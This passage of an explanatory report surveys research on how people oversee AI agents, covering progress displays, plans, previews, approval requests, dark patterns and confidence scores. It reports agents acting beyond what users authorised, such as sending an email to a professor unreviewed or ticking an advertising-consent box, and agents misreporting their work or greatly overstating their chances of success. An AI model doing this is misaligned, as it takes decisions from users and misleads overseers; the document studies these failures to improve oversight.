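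In Yocco's research, insurance experts tended to start a quote, switch to another tab and judge the system only by the final price. If the price looked wrong, they needed an explanation, but it had disappeared with the progress display. Yocco therefore recommends keeping a record that users can open afterwards.

### Counting goals instead of steps

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) is a prototype for supervising several agents at once. It tracks progress by goal, meaning a state the user wants, such as having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. Searching for flights and checking out are tasks that may lead to that state, and OrchVis hides them unless the user opens them. Before the run, it turns the user's request into goals that the user can edit and gives each goal conditions that software can check.

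During the run, a verifier compares the results with these conditions. For each subgoal, it reports whether the agents have achieved it, along with a satisfaction score:

S = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the museum order has four hard conditions: a Saturday visit, two tickets, one student price and a confirmed order. The user would also like a slot before 3 pm and tickets by email. An order for Sunday that meets every other condition scores 3/4 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1.25, while a Saturday order that meets all four requirements but neither preference scores 1.00. In this example, the wrong order scores higher whenever λ is above 0.25, so a display should not show the score without also showing whether the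 order meets every requirement.

The five extra steps in the ticket example would not make this display jump, because the order would still be one unachieved goal, but the display might not change for most of the run. Its ticks deserve more confidence than a model's unchecked ones. They can still be wrong, because the conditions depend on how the system interprets the request and, when the evidence is text or an image, a language model has to extract the facts before the verifier can check them.

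OrchVis also flags conflicting goals, such as a flight and an evening show at clashing times. It pauses only the affected work and suggests fixes. Zhou presented the design without a user study, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch more errors.

### Whether visible effort raises trust

A running list of steps also makes an agent look hard-working, and people may value the apparent effort regardless of what it achieves. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, showed this with a mock travel website. They asked 266 people to search for the same trip and gave everyone identical results, either at once or after 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. On a seven-point scale of perceived value, those who saw the list gave the service 5.36 on average,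 compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slower one, then chose between them. When the slower site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it, respectively.

Buell and Norton call this the labour illusion. They argue that people who see effort made for them feel grateful and value the service more in return. The amount of work seemed to matter little, since perceived value did not differ significantly whether the site searched 3 sources or 36.

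The illusion can backfire when people see that the result is poor. On a mock dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for those who got such a match instantly. This may not protect users of agents, because they may not notice a poor result. If an agent books a ticket for the wrong day, for example, the user won't notice the mistake until they check the date.

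Delay alone can have a similar effect with chatbots. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with the same model, and delayed the start of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People with the shortest delay rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Participants often took the wait as a sign that the model was deliberating, though long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability. The delay did not noticeably change how they used the chatbot, for example how often they sent prompts.

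Slow responses can also lower people's opinion of a system. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated slower virtual agents as less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. People may expect quicker replies in a free-flowing conversation than when they ask for help with a task.

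Many chatbots now display "thinking" while the user waits for a reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit and a difficult feeling. Before the reply, one group saw a five-second statement that stressed expertise, another saw one that stressed emotional support, and a third saw no statement. The same prompt produced the final advice in all three groups.

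On a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", the expertise group rated the chatbot 71.6, the emotional support group 65.4, and the group that saw no thinking 61.7. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

The "thinking" in this experiment was a statement about the model's values that the researchers had prompted it to write, not a record of how it reached its advice. In the expertise group, they had prompted it to stress reliable knowledge. One participant still felt that the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources".

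The ten-point difference is weaker evidence about trust than it looks, because only one of the scale's four questions was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the user. The group shown no thinking also had no five-second pause, so the delay may account for part of the difference.

These experiments make it likely that a display of effort can improve people's opinion of an agent even when its work is no better. They don't show that people then check the work less, because none measured whether users caught errors and none involved an agent acting on a user's behalf. Showing real work can still be useful. Unlike an animation, a list of the sites an agent has searched lets the user spot one it missed.

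### What users could do during a short wait

Many agent runs last a minute or two, long enough to be boring but too short for much other work. To study these waits, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's running record hard to follow, and watching it often felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven reported using their phones or social media. They could end up away for longer than they intended.

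Pu and colleagues propose that users think about the task while the agent works on it. They built Sidecar (unrelated to Sidekick, the coloured status window), a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. A second AI system reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the work produced so far. It lists decisions the agent has made without being asked, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests ideas worth exploring. Users can ask it questions and draft their next instruction, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's work or send the agent anything on its own.

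Sixteen employees of a large technology company tested Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web applications, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. Each task took about 15 minutes. There were 119 waits in total, with a median length of just over a minute. The table shows how participants spent the waits and their median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
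|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of making progress during the wait | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Feeling involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Participants stayed with the task more but found it more tiring. Part of the extra effort was working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's work, especially when the suggestions concerned steps well ahead of the current one. One participant described a loop in which each suggestion led to another before they had dealt with the first. Five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, so the effect might fade with daily use.

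The most promising result for oversight is that six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised partway through that they wanted a different game from the one the agent was building, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

Whether people catch more errors this way is still unknown. Pu and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the agent's work or count how many mistakes participants missed. Time spent on the agent's tab is a poor substitute for such a count, because many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, relying on a second AI system to pick out the decisions that mattered.

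## Plans, previews and approval requests: showing what an agent will do next

Even an accurate progress display covers work the agent has already done. A tick beside "choose a date" means the agent has chosen one. The user can still fix a wrong date while the tickets are in the basket, but once the agent has paid, they may have to ask the museum for a refund. Some interfaces therefore announce an action before the agent takes it.

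### Four kinds of advance notice

| Form | When it appears | In the ticket example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the agent starts | "Find a Saturday slot, select two tickets, pay" | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Mark on the next element | Seconds before a click | An outline around "Sunday 14:00" | Users who are looking elsewhere |
| Preview of the result | When the result is ready but not yet final | The whole order, with day, ticket types and price | Anything the preview leaves out |
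| Request for approval | Before a particular step | "Pay €27?" with two buttons | Every step for which the agent does not ask |

If the user does nothing, an agent goes ahead after showing a mark but waits for an answer after making a request. It may do either after showing a plan or preview. Chrome's auto browse, for example, waits for the user to click "Start Task" under the plan.

An agent can go wrong when it turns the user's goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. Data & Society (2026) calls this problem the "goal-plan-execution gap". If a user wants a Saturday booking, reading the plan lets them catch an agent that intends to book Sunday, but not one that intends to book Saturday and later clicks the wrong date.

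People who use agents heavily do much of their oversight in advance. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started and worked out plans with it, in addition to watching it and reviewing its work afterwards.

### Legible actions

Someone working beside a robot arm needs to know which object it is reaching for before it gets there. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and with confidence.

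These two properties can conflict. Suppose an arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand side by side. A straight path is predictable, but for much of the way it looks almost the same as a path to the right cup. Swinging out to the left first is less expected but reveals the target sooner.

The legibility score is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the movement, with early moments counting for more:

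Legibility = ∫ P(G | movement up to t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G is the true goal, and both integrals run from the start of the movement to its end at time T. The weight f(t) can be T − t, which is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. P is based on the assumption that people expect efficient movement, so a goal becomes less probable if the movement so far is a detour on the way to it. The score is 1 if an observer is certain of the right goal from the start.

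The same calculation works for an agent's clicks. Suppose a ticket order takes five actions, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a watching user initially thinks Saturday and Sunday equally likely. If the agent picks the day in its last action, the score is (0.5 × 14 + 1 × 1) ÷ 15, or about 0.53. If it picks the day first, the score is 1. The tickets ordered are the same, but in the second case the user has four more actions in which to object. Picking the day first also scores higher when the agent picks the wrong day, since legibility concerns the goal the agent is actually pursuing.

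Exaggerating an action to reveal its goal helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, varied how far a robot's movements departed from the expected path and tested them on people without experience of robots. Departures up to a certain size made the goal easier to infer, but larger ones confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. A software agent has less need for such detours because it can write its goal on the screen.

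### What operators do with a fuller plan

Experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles have tested how much information a plan should include. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had participants direct a mixed group of vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants used three versions of the display, based on the three levels of the transparency model. One showed basic information about the plans, one added the agent's reasoning, and one also added the expected outcomes and their uncertainty.

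Participants were better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fuller displays. They also trusted the agent more, but the improvement in both kinds of decision shows that they were not simply agreeing more often. The extra information did not increase workload or response time, although earlier research had suggested it might.

A later systematic review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir covered 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, transparency tended to improve their situational awareness and performance without adding mental workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the extra information fitted into the main display.

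These operators had good conditions for judging a plan. Mercado's participants could compare the plan with an alternative, they had information the agent lacked, and judging plans was their job. The agent was also wrong often enough to keep them alert. By contrast, someone who asks an agent for museum tickets sees only one plan, which is usually fine, and wants to get on with something else.

### Plans for everyday tasks

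Several research agents let users change the plan. Cocoa shows a list of steps that users can reorder, rewrite or delete, and Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets them revise a written plan before and during the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which such systems performed better than agents working alone. However, these systems also let people help in other ways, so the studies don't show how much of the gain came from the plan.

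In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. They independently varied whether people could edit the agent's plan and whether they approved or corrected each action during the run. They chose the tasks so that the agent's plan was correct in three and faulty in three. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

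The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene in the run. The trust percentages are derived from the calibration scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
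| Weekday alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, but the success rates of the runs ranged from 0% to 98%. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions in one step. It looked complete because it mentioned both, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The Japan plan was correct, but during the run the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error nobody could have seen in the plan.

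He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans can mislead users. Their calibration score somewhat understates how well people judged the plans, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable, for example, since it worked 78% of the time. But the strict scoring doesn't explain the result on the currency task, where nine in ten people trusted a plan that never worked.

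Letting people edit the plan did not improve their calibration. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and on average the plans got slightly worse. In the currency task, editing raised success from zero to 10–13%. In the alarm task, where the plan was already right, success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. The strict format, which required one action for each main step, may have caused some of the damage. A product could check the format automatically, but users could still make a good plan worse.

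Approving each action helped most with the Japan trip, where success rose from 6% to 23%, or from 3% to 22% among people who could also edit the plan. More than three-quarters of the runs still failed, even though users could see the wrong itinerary and reject it. Approving actions also did not make users' trust in the outcome more accurate, and being involved in both planning and execution made the work more demanding.

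The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so we can't infer much about current agents from its failure rates. Better models write fewer faulty plans, but users still have to tell faulty plans from sound ones by reading them, and people in this experiment were poor at that.

### Preventing errors and correcting them

Plans can make a run safer even if people are no better at spotting mistakes in it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people work with agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided decisions between the person and the agent and in how closely the person took part. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as strongly once such an action was visible.

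An example shows why the two results are worth separating. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 30 of 100 tasks without a plan and in 15 of 100 with one, and users stop a third of these actions in both cases. Then 20 harmful actions go through without a plan and 10 with one. The plan halves the number of harmful actions that go through, but users still catch the same share. A company that counts only harmful outcomes might conclude that its users have become better at supervising the agent, and rely on them to catch errors that no plan could prevent.

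Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences between situations were in trust. Their accounts suggest that to intervene, they needed both controls and the ability to recognise, while the agent was working, that a moment called for their judgement. A stop button doesn't help a user who mistakes the click on "Sunday" for a routine step. Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the decisive moments stand out rather than simply involve people as much as possible.

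### A missed preview and four croissants

The lightest way to point out such a moment is to mark the button the agent will press next. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) gave 14 employees of a technology company a tool for designing a browser agent. The participants then ran their agents on a coffee chain's website. If they switched on previews, a blue mark appeared on the element the agent was about to use, and the agent waited five seconds before acting.

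One participant switched off the previews and hid the descriptions of the agent's actions in the chat, to avoid overloading users with information. The participant then did not notice when the agent added four croissants to the cart. Another participant discovered only on the way to the checkout that the cart held four items instead of one.

The study did not compare people with and without the blue mark, so we don't know whether it would have helped the first participant. The study does show how easily people lose track of an agent, even when watching it is their only task. Seven of the 14 participants were at times unsure whether the agent was running, stuck, stopped or waiting for them. Seven had trouble following both the web page on the left and the chat on the right. Seven paused the agent to catch up, and one gave up on the chat and watched only the page.

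A mark can be more reliable than a written description of the next step, because the program can draw it from the same command it is about to carry out, whereas the model writes the description separately and can get it wrong. When one participant asked for a large latte, the agent put a medium one in the cart but wrote "large" in its reasoning. A mark on the medium button would have contradicted the text. But it would have helped only someone watching the page during the five-second pause before the click, and pausing that long before every click would make a long task much slower.

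### The agent that emailed a professor

A preview of the result takes less of the user's attention because the user checks one thing instead of many small actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied what happens without a preview. Twenty computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with a person's files, browser and messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the user first.

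On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

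The importance of the task does not explain the difference. The students also had the agent identify the final version of an assignment for submission, where a mistake could hurt their grade. They trusted the agent with this and felt little need for it to ask, and they could check its answer before submitting. They can't take back an email once the agent sends it, and another person reads it.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret an action they had not authorised even if the agent did it well. The evidence that this regret occurs even when the agent does well is mixed. Students rated the success of the email at 3.70, the lowest of the five tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect doubts about the email itself. The tasks also differed in several ways, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from irreversibility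 and how much from the outside reader.

Afterwards, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. These answers are good evidence of what people want, but they don't show that people would find a mistake in a preview. The experiment with plans showed that these are separate questions.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Dark patterns are web page designs that trick visitors into agreeing to something. A page may tick a box in advance, hide a fee until the last step, or phrase a question so that the natural answer gives away personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns. They then compared the best-performing agent working alone, people working alone, and people supervising that agent with the power to override it at any time.

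The agents often failed to recognise the tricks. Even when their written reasoning mentioned one, they tended to put finishing the task first. In one case, an agent subscribing to a content creator mistook a box about personalised advertising for a required part of the form and ticked it without asking the user.

Supervision helped, but people and agents working together still fell for some of the designs. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors suffered from attentional tunnelling, concentrating on one part of the display and missing what happened in another. Supervising also added mental effort, and the controls limited what people could do. Like the people who lost track of the coffee order, supervisors had to follow both a web page and an agent, and here the page was designed to mislead them.

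The ticked box also shows a weakness in approval requests. If the agent decides when to ask, it will ask only about steps it recognises as important, and an effective dark pattern makes an important step look trivial. A fixed rule outside the model, such as always asking before the agent shares personal data, would cover more of these cases, but the program applying the rule would still have to detect that ticking a particular box shares data.

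### Approving without reading

Asking users to approve everything works poorly because people stop reading requests that arrive too often. This problem is older than AI agents. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen while installing an app.

Coding agents now often ask programmers for approval to run a command, open a file or install a package. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely.

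Careful review of the code does not make up for this. An agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file and expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. A developer who checks every line may therefore miss the most harmful thing the agent did.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Awareness may not be the cause, because people who give agents more freedom also reported more approvals without close review, and they may run into more incidents. Still, the finding suggests that telling people about the danger is not enough to make them review actions closely.

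The 61% figure relies on developers' own accounts, and "at least one type of action" could mean a harmless command that they had approved many times before. Approving that at a glance is sensible. We can't tell from the survey how often a careless approval let through something harmful.

Wu and colleagues report that, across millions of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead step in when they see a problem. This may be a better use of their attention if they are watching and can still undo the action. The records of interruptions don't include errors that users never noticed.

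### Keeping requests for the steps that matter

If people will read only a few approval requests, the agent should ask about the steps most likely to be harmful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times during a task and one of those steps is harmful. A user who reads 8 requests at random has a 20% chance of seeing it. If a filter cuts the 40 requests to 8 and keeps the harmful one 90% of the time, a user who reads all 8 has a 90% chance of seeing it. In the other 10% of cases, the agent takes the harmful step without asking the user.

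So the idea's value depends on how well a filter can pick out the steps that need confirmation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that an agent may not need to interrupt for steps that only read information, but may need confirmation before it changes something. Software can apply this rule easily, but the rule is rough, because reading a file can expose a secret and the user can undo some changes, such as adding tickets to a basket, with one click. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also calls for explicit rules for transferring money, deleting things, handling passwords, changing permissions and sending messages to others. These recommendations fit the students' reaction to the email better than the first rule does.

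Users seem to want more than warnings about risk. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and only two preferred it to check in solely when something risky or unexpected came up. Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way. The advantage of milestone check-ins is that the user looks at the work even if no filter has flagged a problem.

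Hedwig, a coding agent, learns when to ask developers for approval. Developers can set firm rules, such as a folder the agent may never edit, and a program outside the AI model enforces them. For other actions, the program calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead and lists the action for later inspection, or stops to ask for approval and gives a short reason.

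In a small test, Hedwig and Claude Code carried out the same two programming tasks, which involved 11 changes to files. The researchers invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig learned their preferences from simulated decisions, while Claude Code received them as written rules. Another AI model judged which changes each developer would want to see.

| | Hedwig | Claude Code with written rules |
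|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer: 4 requests needed | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked 2 times, both needed |
| Permissive developer: no requests needed | Asked 4 times | Did not ask |

Claude Code did not raise two changes that its written rules told it to raise, which supports keeping the decision about when to ask outside the model. Hedwig asked too often, and all four of its requests to the permissive developer were unnecessary. The test used 11 changes, invented developers and an AI model as judge, so it shows how the design behaves but not whether it helps real people.

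Learning from approvals also carries a risk that this test could not reveal. Each time a developer approves a change, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about similar ones. If the developer approves without reading, Hedwig can treat those approvals as a sign of trust and stop asking about changes that nobody has examined. Hedwig does record how carefully developers review changes, which could limit the problem, and its firm rules apply whatever the developer approves.

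Pista, an agent for Excel, uses fixed criteria to decide when to pause. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight people who tried an earlier version found that too many small steps disrupted their work, and that steps combining too many operations were hard to check. Pista therefore pauses only when it has changed data or formulas, or has made a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it fills. The user can ask about the step, correct it or move on. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one. Pausing after a change is safe enough in a spreadsheet, where the user can go back, but an agent sending an email has to pause before it sends.

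Sixteen people used both Pista and a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. On average, they met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% without it. The average number of problems detected per session, including those the tool pointed out, was 2.12 with Pista and 1.75 without it. Both differences are small for a study of this size. After using Pista, participants gave clearly fuller explanations of what the agent had done, so the pauses helped them understand the work.

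They also said they trusted Pista more because they could check each step. One participant who trusted it more kept checking by hand, but another "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". People completed about the same share of the task correctly with either version, so there was little reason to check Pista's work less thoroughly.

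## How an agent's confidence is estimated, and how accurate the estimate is

Pausing an agent takes up the user's time even when its work is fine. A confidence score, a number or mark for how likely an answer, a step or a whole task is to be right, could show users what to check. In the hypothetical case of the 100 ticket orders, marking 20 as doubtful let the user catch eight errors instead of two. A real score can do this only if it is usually lower for wrong orders, which depends on how the software produces it.

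### Four sources of a confidence score

| Source | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the model's own wording was | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Stated percentage | The number the model writes when asked how likely success is | One extra question |
| Agreement among repeated attempts | How often the agent reaches the same result | Several runs of the same task |
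| Predictor trained on whole runs | How closely a run resembles earlier successful ones | Records of runs with known outcomes |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can estimate the model's confidence by averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities over the last step or the whole run. A high average means that the model had few close alternatives to its wording, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, an agent that has misread the museum's calendar may write "Sunday" with a probability near 1. The average can also be low when the model would give the same answer every time, because wordings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", split the probability between them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification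 for LLM Agents*, add that the length of the output distorts these scores, and that agents' runs vary widely in length.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this is the only practical method for people who use the leading closed models through standard interfaces, which don't expose probabilities or internal states. But the model writes the number much as it writes any other text, and nothing ties the number to whatever produced the answer. According to Lin and colleagues, models tend to give high, round numbers, which can shift towards what the user seems to want to hear.

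*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a more elaborate method for closed models. The method builds a structured argument about a single finished run, estimates confidence in each part of the argument and combines the estimates. It needs no token probabilities, repeated runs or training data, and its best version costs 4 to 7 cents per estimate.

To measure agreement, a program runs the task several times and compares the results. If the agent chooses the Saturday slot at 14:00 in eight of ten runs, the score is 80%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and an agent that completes every run will buy ten pairs of tickets, so the program has to stop each run before payment. It also needs a rule for which results count as the same. Differently worded database queries may return the same answer, and identical queries may return different answers if the data changes between runs.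 An agent can also repeat the same mistake. If the museum's calendar starts the week on Monday and the agent assumes it starts on Sunday, it may choose the wrong day in all ten runs.

For the fourth source, a developer collects runs whose outcomes are known and measures features of each run, such as its length and how the token probabilities changed. The developer then fits a formula that predicts success from these measurements. The formula can correct for a model's consistent overconfidence, but it becomes unreliable when new tasks differ from those in the collected runs.

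### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A score c is calibrated if, for every value p it can take,

Pr(success | c = p) = p

In practice, researchers sort tasks into bins by their stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, and N is the total number of tasks. Zero is the best score, though the result depends partly on where the researchers set the bin boundaries.

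Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(c_i > c_j | i succeeded, j failed)

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better:

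Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

If an agent succeeds at a rate p and always states the same confidence c, its Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². An agent that succeeds 22% of the time but always states 77% confidence scores 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47. If it always stated 22%, the second term would be zero and it would score 0.17.

The table compares four invented sets of estimates for 100 tasks, of which 22 succeed. In the last two rows, the estimator picks out 20 promising tasks, of which 14 succeed. Eight of the other 80 succeed.

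| Estimates | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% for every task | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 22% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 95% for the promising 20, 75% for the rest | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 70% for the promising 20, 10% for the rest | 0 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The estimates in the second row are perfectly calibrated but don't help a user decide which results to check. Those in the third row are much too high, but they rank the tasks as well as those in the fourth. A developer with records of past results could turn the third row into the fourth by relabelling 95% as 70% and 75% as 10%. Relabelling can't improve the ranking in the second row, because every task there has the same number. Poor discrimination is therefore harder to fix than poor calibration.

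### From confidence in a step to confidence in the task

An interface also needs to make clear whether a confidence score covers a single step or the whole task. Suppose a task has twenty independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a 90% chance of completing it, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. An interface that showed "98%" next to every step could make the task look safe, even though it would fail about one time in three.

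But steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. Similarly, the true success rate for the twenty steps could be anywhere from 60%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 98%, if all the failures occur in the same runs.

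Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the probability that all the steps succeed, if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Those chances are hard to measure for late steps because few runs reach them without an error.

When Lin and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, success at one step tended to go with success at earlier steps, and multiplying the steps' probabilities of success gave too low an estimate for all but the shortest runs. Multiplication also underestimates success for agents that notice a failed step and try again. Overconfident step scores raise the estimate, so the errors may partly cancel out, or one may outweigh the other.

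Asking the agent for its confidence in the whole task avoids the multiplication but isn't necessarily more informative. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all points in the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

### Agents that succeed 22% of the time and predict 77%

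Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested stated confidence on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that typically involve several files. Three models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success at different times:

- Before the work, it read the task and the existing code.
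- During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change, with one of two instructions. The ordinary one asked how likely the change was to be correct, and the other told it to look for bugs first.

The table shows the results before and after the work. Some of the average estimates are calculated from the gaps Kaddour and colleagues report between predicted and actual success.

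| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after, bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
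| ECE after, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after, bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely distinguished good work from bad. Gemini's Brier score for the ordinary review was 0.65, worse than the 0.47 it would have received if every estimate had been 77%, because most of its estimates were close to 100%.

For every model, the ordinary review of the finished work separated successes from failures slightly less well than the estimate made beforehand. The differences in AUROC are small, though, and with only 22 to 35 successes per model they could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting.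 After seeing a tidy piece of code, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the code failed.

The bug search gave the best-calibrated estimates of those made before or after the work. On a task about a missing search field, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-searching reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. The bug search cost an average of $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

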